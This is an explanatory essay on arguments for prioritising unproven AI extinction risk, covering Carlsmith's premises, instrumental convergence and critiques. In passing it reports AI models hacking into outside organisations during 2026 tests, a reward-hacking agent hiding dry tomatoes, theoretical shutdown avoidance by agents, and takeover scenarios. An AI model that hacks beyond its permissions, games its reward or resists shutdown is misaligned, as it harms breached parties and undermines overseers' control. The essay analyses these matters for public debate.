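# How to justify giving priority to AI risk before the danger is proven

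## What does it mean to argue for acting on an unproven danger?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, for instance by taking control of the world for good. The British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and researchers have since described many routes to a catastrophe, such as a system escaping its operators or helping a terrorist find a lethal pathogen. Nobody has proved that any of these routes would work. No such catastrophe has happened before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how often one occurs. An Associated Press reporter who examined the question in September 2026 found no widely accepted estimate of when one might come and no consensus on how likely it is (ABC11,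 *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

Governments, companies and funders have to decide what to do in the meantime, and carrying on as before is also a decision.

### Two different questions

First-order arguments about AI risk try to establish whether AI is dangerous. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander had such an argument in public in the autumn of 2026. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any real intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been more capable than the last, and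 that nobody has a compelling reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of the human level. Learning more about minds and computers could in principle settle this disagreement.

Meta-level arguments are about how people should treat a danger that they can neither prove nor dismiss. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explains agreeing to advise a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute without being an expert or sharing its founder's degree of alarm. Gowers did not know how worried to be and, because the stakes were so high, wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the question. That reasoning includes no claim about how AI systems work. Bengio, one of the pioneers of the methods behind current AI, goes further in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. Bengio argues that because the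 basic case is plausible and the stakes are so high, people should want very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

A meta-level argument needs some first-order support, or it would apply equally to any danger someone invented. Bengio more or less accepts this, granting that requests to stop talking about catastrophe would make sense if the people making them had a strong argument that it is impossible. Someone who finds the first-order case overwhelming, on the other hand, hardly needs the meta-level one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, that if researchers build superintelligence (AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities) with anything like present methods, human extinction is "the expected outcome". Someone who accepts this can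 conclude that a drastic policy is needed without any theory of how to handle doubt. Meta-level reasoning matters most to people between these two positions, including Gowers and probably most readers.

### Expected value and two ways of being wrong

The usual tool for decisions under uncertainty is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose engineers estimate a 2% chance that a dam will burst this year, which would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 lives, although the actual toll will be either zero or 1,000. A repair that lowers the chance to 1% saves ten lives in expectation, which the town can weigh against the price of the repair.

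Gowers applies the same arithmetic to AI. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is more than eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point. But the result depends on that figure, which Gowers assumes for the example and does not try to estimate. The figure is also the amount by which the work would change the risk, and the size of the risk itself is not part of the calculation. This distinction is the main point of *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A person may think catastrophe quite likely and still see no reason to donate, if the donation would make no difference.

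Uncertainty leaves room for two mistakes. A false alarm is acting against a danger that was not real, and a missed alarm is failing to act against one that was. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a missed one and p for the probability that the danger is real. Assume for simplicity that the action would work. Then acting is the better bet when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

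If failing to act on a real danger would be 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/100, or 1%. If acting on a false alarm were eleven times as bad as before, and failing to act on a real danger were just as bad as before, the threshold would rise to 11/110, or 10%. It would be higher still if the measure might fail against a real danger.

People who disagree about AI often disagree about F, the harm done by a false alarm. Slowing down in response to a false alarm could delay medical advances. Bengio concedes this, saying that it may be worth finding the cure for cancer a bit later in exchange for controlling the risk. M, the harm done by a missed alarm, raises a different problem. When a missed alarm means the death of everyone, M is so large that even a probability close to zero would justify almost any measure. Some people take this as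 a reason to distrust the formula, at least when the probabilities are tiny.

### A scale of responses

A call to "take AI risk seriously" can mean almost anything from spending an afternoon reading about it to banning AI worldwide. Five responses are worth separating, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Response | What it involves | What its defender has to show, beyond the row above |
|---|---|---|
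| Attention | Time and thought from researchers, officials and the press | Nobody has good grounds for dismissing the danger |
| Research funding | Money and careers spent on measuring and reducing the danger | The work could achieve something, and is worth more than other uses of the money |
| Disclosure | Duties on developers to report what their systems can do and to let outsiders test them | Developers know things the public needs and will not reliably volunteer them |
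| Restriction | Limits on what developers may build or release, or how fast | The danger is likely enough to justify the lost benefits, and the limits would reduce it |
| Prohibition | A ban on building some kind of system at all | No milder measure would do, and states could enforce the ban |

The threshold formula explains why responses further down the table need a stronger case. A false alarm that stops an industry does much more damage than one that takes up a few years of some researchers' time, so the danger must be more probable to justify the risk. The later responses also depend on practical claims that have little to do with AI systems themselves, such as the claim that rival companies and countries would also observe a limit. The order is only a rule of thumb, though. A ban on a type of system that nobody has built yet might cause smaller losses today than a general slowdown that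 holds back products already in use.

Some critics object even to giving unproven AI risks attention. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow rich. Bengio, who has heard this complaint in person, answers that nobody tells climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of child labourers, and that people worried about present harms and those worried about future ones both want public oversight of AI. That is a fair reply to the demand for silence, but Lennard's objection still has some force wherever newspaper space and officials' time are scarce.

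Jacob Tsimerman, the mathematician who founded the institute that Gowers advises, is an example of the second response. Tsimerman announced a move into AI safety immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. On disclosure, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the leading companies, including offices, access badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI have both committed to this.

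Proposed restrictions vary in scope. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei argued in a June essay that testing for certain dangers should be mandatory and that the government should have legal power to block or deter dangerous deployments. In the essay itself, he feared that early policy moves were at least a year behind the technology. *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), from the AI governance organisations CeSIA, The Future Society, and AI Safety Connect, calls more narrowly for limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems.

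The best-known demand for prohibition dates from October 2025. Its signatories want developing superintelligence banned until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) wants governments to impose such a ban now, "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

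### Talking past each other

Much of the disagreement comes from people defending one response while their critics attack another. An advocate says that a danger of this size surely deserves study, and a critic replies that nobody should shut down an industry because of a science-fiction story. Neither has answered the other, and both can be right, because a danger can deserve study without justifying a shutdown.

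Pinker calls most of the doomsday scenarios "preposterous" in a letter that ran under a subheading acknowledging that the dangers of AI are real. Pinker's longer essay two months later, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), separates AI safety from AI doom. It opens with a scenario, which Alexander co-wrote, where an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also accepts that AI poses many real risks, and thinks the constant talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. Neither position rules out safety research or a duty of disclosure, so advocates and sceptics alike would be wrong to treat either as a case for doing nothing.

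Advocates add to the confusion when they bundle their requests. Stop the Race to Replace Humans' declaration *Say No To Reckless AI* demands both that companies describe their systems honestly and that superintelligence be prohibited. The first demand would be reasonable even if the risk of extinction were zero, but the second depends on much more. Someone who signs for the sake of the first also lends support to the second. Someone makes a less visible version of the same mistake by defending the modest claim that the danger deserves thought, then proceeding as though the argument had established the need for a ban.

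Sorting the requests does not settle every dispute. Pinker would still disagree with Bensinger and colleagues even if they were all discussing the same policy, because they have very different beliefs about the danger.

The phrase "low probability, high stakes" is a poor summary of the debate, because many of the people who worry about AI do not think the probability is low. Bengio argues that the stakes would demand attention even if it were, but he grants this only for the sake of argument. In a 2024 survey cited by Alexander (2026) in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Such figures may not be reliable, and other prominent researchers, including Yann LeCun, say they are not worried. But even a low probability would not end the discussion. Lewis (2023),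 in *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian*, points out that people routinely insure against, or try to prevent, risks of one in a million.

### The debate in late 2026

In 2023 Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement commits its signatories to little beyond attention and effort. During 2026 the argument shifted toward restricting AI. The heads of leading companies now discuss restriction, which most of them had left to campaigners and academics a few years earlier.

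The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, is the most thorough official assessment. It judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for a "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It also described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. The report's evidence ended in December 2025, before the incidents that bear most directly on its judgement about loss of control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, and days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Some observers noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails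 in these cases, and neither came anywhere near a catastrophe.

In September Amodei published a plan for slowing down AI development and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards. Altman agreed that development should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Huamani found the industry split, with some executives resenting the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Later that month world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted practical solutions to follow.

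Pinker's long essay against AI doom appeared on 23 November. The next day, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

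## Why is the case hard to make in detail, and what can a simpler one show?

Sceptics often ask people who fear AI to explain, step by step, how it would kill or disempower everyone. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, quotes an AI investor complaining that "the doomers never describe in convincing detail how things will go bad". The complaint is understandable, since an engineer who calls a bridge unsafe can usually point to the crack. Nielsen, a physicist who believes that superintelligence poses an existential risk, came to think that nobody should expect a bulletproof argument on either side. One alternative is to start from premises that hardly anyone would dispute and draw a weaker conclusion.

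### Nielsen's persuasion paradoxes

Nielsen describes three "persuasion paradoxes". The most direct way to show that something could end the world is to describe a method for ending it. In Nielsen's example, instructions for an antimatter bomb that almost anyone could follow would be a much better argument than speculating that a superintelligence might find them, but they would also endanger the world. Even working out a few of the missing steps would help anyone who wanted to do the rest. People who worry about AI therefore have a good reason to keep their accounts vague, and critics then dismiss those accounts as vague.

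Missing detail is usually evidence against a danger, and this paradox weakens that evidence. If astronomers had a 90% chance of having published the path of an asteroid heading for Earth by now, their silence would cut the odds that it exists to 10% of what they were. If responsible people would publish a dangerous recipe only 10% of the time, silence would leave the odds that it exists at 90% of what they were. But somebody with no recipe can also claim to be keeping quiet for safety's sake. The excuse also doesn't cover every kind of scenario. Publishing the design of a pathogen is dangerous, but publishing an account of how a company could lose track of its own AI agents would mostly help the company.

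A strong warning may also prevent the disaster it predicts. Nielsen thinks governments would have been much less likely to build nuclear weapons if someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that they would set the atmosphere on fire. Fears about the climate have likewise helped renewable energy grow faster than fossil fuels. So when a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or led people to prevent the catastrophe. A forecaster can reduce this problem by saying what will happen if people don't change what they are doing, and what signs to expect before it does.

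The last paradox is that if a human can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence, so the description cannot show what a superintelligence would add. Novelists have the same trouble writing characters much cleverer than themselves. This is probably the least serious of the paradoxes for people who are worried, because an AI system could also take a route that humans can describe, and one workable route would be enough. But it helps explain why critics find some scenarios too ordinary to need a superintelligence and others too much like magic.

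Nielsen says that these obstacles remain whether the worry is well founded or "total baloney", and that they also make it harder to argue against the risk. The objection that nobody has produced a concrete scenario is reasonable for many dangers, but it carries less weight for AI because people have reasons not to produce one. A sceptic also can't rule out routes that no human has thought of. Nielsen thinks this is partly why so many people fall back on "vibe and tribe" when they choose a side.

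Nielsen tries to avoid this difficulty by starting with a question about physics and existing technology, leaving AI out. The question, put to an imaginary all-knowing oracle, is whether there is a simple recipe by which a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world. Quite a few scientists with a broad knowledge of technology told Nielsen that they found such recipes plausible. If recipes exist, people must hope that a superintelligence could not find them, that its safeguards would keep them from its users, or that no user would be willing and able to carry one out. Nielsen strongly doubts all three hopes. But disaster by this route requires all of them to fail, along with the hope that no recipe exists. If each of the four had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be 1/16, or about 6%.

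### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a real calculation of this kind. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how having power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. The worry is that these systems would seek power because it is useful for so many goals. Carlsmith split this worry into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

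| Premise | Probability, given those above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
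| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the separate premises.

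Premises 3 and 5 lower the total the most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances, but was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it actually met. Testing should catch many problems, and a system would pretend to be safe only if it had a rather specific set of motives. For premise 5, a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is still far from the end of human control. Carlsmith thought that failures before that point could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements. The estimate therefore already includes Nielsen's point about warnings, and is lower than it would be if people never reacted.

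All this detail lets a critic say exactly where the argument goes wrong, but every premise is also another place to disagree, and small disagreements multiply. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the answer to 12%, while subtracting ten lowers it to under 2%. It would be very hard to show that one of these sets of guesses is better than the others. Carlsmith acknowledged this uncertainty, reporting that low and high inputs gave answers from about 0.1% to about 40%, and that even the central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on Carlsmith's mood.

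### Too many steps, or too good a story?

Some people more worried than Carlsmith blame the method for the low figure. Their objection goes back to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a 2016 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky recalled that the statistician Nate Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and arrived at 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

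There is nothing wrong with multiplying. The probability that A, B and C all happen is

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and that is a theorem. The mistakes are in the numbers that people put into it. They forget that a candidate who has won four stages must be stronger than they thought, and even people who know the rule find it hard to adjust far enough for a surprise that they are only imagining. They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. They also shy away from high figures. Somebody who never goes above 80% for any step will give ten steps in a row a chance of at most 11%, and twenty steps about 1%, whatever the subject.

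Rob Bensinger, who co-wrote *The Problem*, raised the objection in the comments on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He pointed out that a 5% estimate means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too high. Carlsmith replied that leaving a claim whole is also risky, because it can hide how many things have to be true at once. A forecaster in the same discussion said that good forecasters often split questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance that something will happen, but this forecaster's own longest chain had four steps.

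Carlsmith also rewrote the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the figures consistent with the longer version.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the choice of what to list also matters. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. One could instead list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and then every doubtful step lowers the chance of safety. Four such steps at 80% each give a 41% chance of reaching that state. People can abuse this approach just as easily, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. Ten independent routes to disaster at 10% each give a 65% chance of disaster, though few readers would object to any single 10%.

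Detail has a different effect in a story, where it can make a claim seem more likely. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 68% of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to provide federal support for unwed mothers and also make a particular cut than to provide the support at all. That cannot be right, because whenever both things happen, the first one happens. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) describes a related error, in which people overestimate the chance that a series of independent events will all happen because they fail to multiply the probabilities.

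Adding detail to a scenario about AI can make it more convincing even as it makes it less probable. The 2030 scenario at the start of Pinker's November essay is almost certainly wrong as a prediction because it is so specific. This is a reason to be wary of vivid stories, and some people also distrust persuasive arguments for unprecedented dangers in general. But refuting one scenario does little to refute the broader worry, which covers many others.

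### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the main reason for believing premises 3 and 4 rather than the arithmetic. This reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all seek power because it would help with any of them. Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks people conflate three claims: that power would be useful for many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is the strongest. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if certain to get away with it, because fairness and other people's welfare matter too.

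AI training certainly goes wrong. One agent was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Thorstad answers that such failures are far too mild to support the argument, and that many of them involve very simple systems. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a much more sophisticated model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the right moral reasons.

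Alexander Turner and colleagues also published a mathematical argument in 2021 that agents tend to seek power. They modelled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. Roughly, they proved that for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does best by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so for most shuffles the agent does better by avoiding it.

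Thorstad replies that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Designers could also replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where an agent can only do things like count sheep. By the same theorem, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland, and they could never leave. This sounds absurd because counting shuffles is a poor way to predict what an agent with particular values will do. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but a person who would rather help her doesn't have that preference by luck.

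The criticism of the theorem is convincing. The exchange with GPT-4o is weaker evidence, because a model's answer about a hypothetical plan is a poor guide to how it will act during a long task. In July 2026, a month after Thorstad's paper, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, though those models could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Even so, the break-ins fell far short of an attempt to take permanent control of humanity.

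Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish the strong claim about power. Carlsmith did not treat it as established either, and gave premise 3 only a 40% probability. A reader persuaded by Thorstad might cut premise 3 to 10% and premise 4 to 30%, which would lower the product to 0.6%, or about one in 170. That is much smaller than 5%, but it would still be strange to ignore a risk of that size when it is the risk of humans permanently losing control.

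### Flint's minimal argument

Shortening a long argument can hide steps instead of removing them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sums up the usual case in three steps: superhuman AI systems would probably be goal-directed, their goals would probably be terrible for humans, and so the future would very likely be bad. Grace then points out that "goal-directed" may change its meaning between steps. Companies would pay for a system that tries to make Walmart profitable in roughly the way a good manager does. The deadly kind of system pursues its goal by every effective means, and companies have reasons to avoid it because it would also cause smaller disasters for its users. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, discusses an even shorter version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise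 contains nearly everything that Carlsmith tried to spell out.

Alex Flint's six-step argument in *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021) is simple because it draws a weaker conclusion. It does not assume that AI systems will have goals or that they will improve suddenly.

1. Every system that now has great power over the future of life, such as government or finance, needs humans as working parts.
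2. People may soon build powerful systems that do not need them, and a change this large deserves attention.
3. People use powerful systems for their own ends, and gradually improve whatever they can tinker with. AI will therefore give humans much more power within years or decades, even if they lose it later.
4. Quick gains in human power have tended to increase existential risk, so this one is a cause for concern.
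5. AI is spreading at the speed that ordinary economic incentives would produce. This suggests that nobody has chosen a wise speed, and that humanity does not have the problem in hand.
6. People could try a great many things, and it would take a watertight argument to show that all of them would fail. So there is probably something that would help.

Steps 1 and 2 hold up well. Flint compares AI at this stage to a newly discovered object in the solar system that moves unlike any planet or comet. Astronomers would want to look at it whether or not it was dangerous.

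Step 4 is more doubtful. Humans surely pose a greater danger to themselves than they did ten thousand years ago, but one upward trend is weak evidence for a general rule. Nuclear weapons account for much of the increase, and antibiotics and electric light for very little, so the kind of power matters as well as the amount. Flint accepts that some gains in power are safe, and compares humanity to a teenager who suddenly receives vast wealth and influence. The step is plausible as a default for people who know nothing more specific about AI, but more specific knowledge should take precedence over it.

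Since Flint wrote step 5 in 2021, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development, but that does not mean development has slowed. Flint also conceded that slowing down would not be enough, because it might only add haphazard regulation to haphazard development.

Step 6 is the weakest. Perhaps some action would help, but people also have to identify it, have the means to take it, and avoid actions that would make matters worse. The same reasoning applies to any problem, and Flint even leaves a little room for doubt about the heat death of the universe. Flint then says that an individual can always make the problem "the top priority in our life" and become willing to let go of everything else, but nothing in the six steps supports a commitment that large.

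Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Flint's post for a newsletter, thought that this sort of argument basically works but establishes only that AI risk is worth looking into. Shah added that justifying the specific things people in the field do, especially their research on giving AI systems the right goals, would take much more specific and detailed arguments. Shah is right, because without any premise about how AI systems will behave, Flint's readers have no basis for choosing between studying the systems' goals, limiting their sale and policing the companies that own them.

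### Chappell's basic argument

Chappell (2026) wrote *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* for fellow philosophers who confidently dismiss the subject. Chappell's argument includes a claim about timing but otherwise assumes very little.

1. Humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later. Nothing in principle prevents it, and nobody should assume that social or political barriers will.
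2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would long survive it. Even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities, humans might gradually lose their power.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment, which call for urgent investigation and investment in precautions.
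5. Therefore the risk from AI calls for urgent investigation and precautions.

Chappell asks anyone who rejects the conclusion to say which premise is false. Premise 1 could be false without much damage to the argument, since a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years does not require certainty that it will come eventually. Some readers of the post rejected premise 2, arguing that such an invention is unlikely in any given decade and that language models lack abilities it would need, such as noticing what they cannot do and learning it efficiently. These may be reasons to think that superintelligence is not close. But putting the chance below 1% means being more than 99% sure that it won't arrive within five years, which is very hard to defend in late 2026, when well-informed people disagree about it.

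Premise 3 is vague. The 1% is the chance that somebody builds something humanity might not survive, so the chance that humanity doesn't survive it is smaller. The risk is 0.1% if catastrophe would follow one time in ten, and 0.001% if it would follow one time in a thousand. A person who held either view could truthfully claim not to be confident. One reader put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million and still agreed that there should be some investigation and precautions, but disputed that more were urgent.

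Chappell's conclusion goes a little further than Shah's verdict on Flint, because it includes precautions as well as study, though it leaves open what form they should take. A critic can also accept premise 4 and reply that nobody is neglecting the risk, now that large companies and several governments take it seriously. If so, the argument supports only what people are already doing. On the scale of responses from attention to prohibition, Chappell's argument makes a good case for attention and a fair one for some research funding, but anything beyond that needs premises he does not supply.

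### Does this prove too much?

A natural objection to minimal arguments is that they would justify worrying about almost anything. We can test this by replacing AI with something else. Suppose a cult announces that a demon will arrive within ten years and may kill everyone. Nobody can strictly prove this false. If high stakes and a lack of proof were enough to justify priority, we would have to fund research on the demon too.

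Chappell's argument does not have this result. Premise 2 needs a positive reason to give the arrival a 1% chance. We have no such reason for the demon, but we do for superintelligence, since some of the world's richest companies are trying to build it and their systems keep improving. If we replace AI with engineered pathogens, the conclusion is that they call for investigation and precautions, which most people already accept.

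This defence makes the argument less minimal than it appears, because it relies on first-order evidence, namely the progress of AI companies. Someone who interprets that evidence very differently can still reject the conclusion. The defence also depends on the probability staying well above the range where people suspect a Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify any demand.

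Flint has more trouble answering the complaint. Cheap fusion would also increase human power quickly, and so might a great improvement in schools, yet few people would call either a cause for concern about human survival. Flint can answer that AI is likely to increase human power faster than anything else now under way. That is a fair reason to look at AI before fusion, but it doesn't fix step 6, which still applies to every problem.

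### A large change may offer little leverage

People may not yet be able to do much about a danger, even if it deserves investigation. Garfinkel (2018) made a related point in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk to effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. An appealing argument among them was that the long-run future matters most and AI will probably change it more than other technologies will, so working on AI must be a good way to influence it. Garfinkel largely accepted the premises but denied that the conclusion follows. Work on AI gives people leverage over the long-run future only if some outcome could still go either way and will then last for a very long time. For example, an Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well for people today would hardly have known where to start.

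Garfinkel then looked at more specific reasons for working on AI and found gaps in them. AI might make war between great powers more likely, but there was too little research to tell, and even a fairly large war might not affect the distant future. Decisions about AI might become permanent, but few past decisions have lasted for many centuries, and people could seldom have predicted which would turn out well. Accidents with powerful systems might be catastrophic, but the published arguments for this relied on thought experiments, such as a machine that turns the world's resources into paperclips, that did not much resemble how engineers train real systems. Garfinkel thought one can put a fairly clear lower limit on how likely work on nuclear war or pandemics is to be useful, but that this was difficult to do for work on AI.

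Garfinkel still thought that AI was possibly the most promising area to work in, because no other area had a decisive case either and probably fewer than a hundred people were working on AI with the very long term in mind. That count is long out of date. Thorstad lists government institutes, companies' laboratories, nonprofits and university centres that now put significant resources into the problem.

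The comparison with 1780 is weakest for the risk of extinction. Steam engines did not threaten to end humanity, so nobody then had the chance to prevent extinction. If AI does threaten it, preventing it would make a lasting difference even if nobody could foresee any other consequence of AI. When an audience member suggested that AI was different in kind from earlier inventions, Garfinkel agreed that humans might eventually hand control to machines and be unable to take it back, but he did not expect this soon. If the handover took a thousand years, people working on it now would have little influence over how it went.

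The value of early work therefore depends a good deal on timing, which makes Chappell's second premise more important than it looks. Someone who thinks superintelligence may arrive within five years has a better reason to start now than someone who only thinks it will be the biggest invention in history. But someone can believe a danger is close and still not know what to do about it. When asked in 2018 what governments should do, Garfinkel hesitated to recommend any substantive policy and suggested that they build expertise and talk more with the private sector.

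## Should we distrust a persuasive argument for an unprecedented danger?

Someone can go through Chappell's argument, find no false premise and still not believe the conclusion. This may be good sense, even if it looks like cheating, in a person who has often believed convincing arguments that turned out to be wrong. It is especially easy to make a mistake when arguing about an unprecedented event, because nothing has happened yet that could expose it.

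### When being convinced is weak evidence

Scott Alexander, Pinker's opponent in the exchange of open letters, called this attitude "epistemic learned helplessness" in a 2013 essay, later reprinted on Slate Star Codex as *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When Alexander was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found his arguments obviously right. Then the rebuttals seemed just as obviously right, and so did the replies to them. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were all convincing but contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and chose to believe the professors of archaeology.

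This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. When an argument convinces somebody, the odds that its conclusion is true should go up by the factor

P(convinced if it is true) / P(convinced if it is false).

Suppose a reader gives a strange claim a 2% chance before hearing the argument, and would find the argument convincing 90% of the time if the claim were true. If the reader would be convinced only 9% of the time when the claim is false, being convinced multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the probability to about 17%. If the reader would be convinced 60% of the time when the claim is false, the probability rises only to about 3%. If the reader would be convinced equally often whether the claim is true or false, the probability should stay at 2%.

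Alexander goes a little further than the rule allows when he says that, on hearing a good argument about the Bronze Age, he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that it was right. A worthless argument leaves the probability unchanged, so a theory that had a 2% chance of being true before the argument still has a 2% chance after it. The difference between 2% and zero hardly matters for a theory about the Bronze Age, but it matters a great deal for human extinction.

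Alexander applies this attitude mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He is glad that some people never acquire it, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He evidently does not apply it to AI.

### Cegłowski and the reply

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski did apply it to AI, in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on Idle Words. He asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. After an hour, their case seems unanswerable. A listener who takes the inside view judges the case on its merits and joins them, while one who takes the outside view notices that they wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they are a cult.

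Cegłowski thinks that AI alarm looks bad from outside too. He says believers expect a godlike being that will either save or destroy them, and he counts four separate ways it is supposed to make them immortal. They say that everyone must act now and that they need money, and they give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas. Many of them are extremely clever, which he sees as a further reason for caution, because clever people can argue well for false conclusions. The talk also objects to the arguments themselves, but this part doesn't depend on those objections. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it approvingly ten years later.

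One of Cegłowski's complaints is out of date. In 2016 he could fairly compare AI risk to string theory, because nobody could test it with the technology of the time. Companies now test their models for dangerous behaviour, and the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened during tests.

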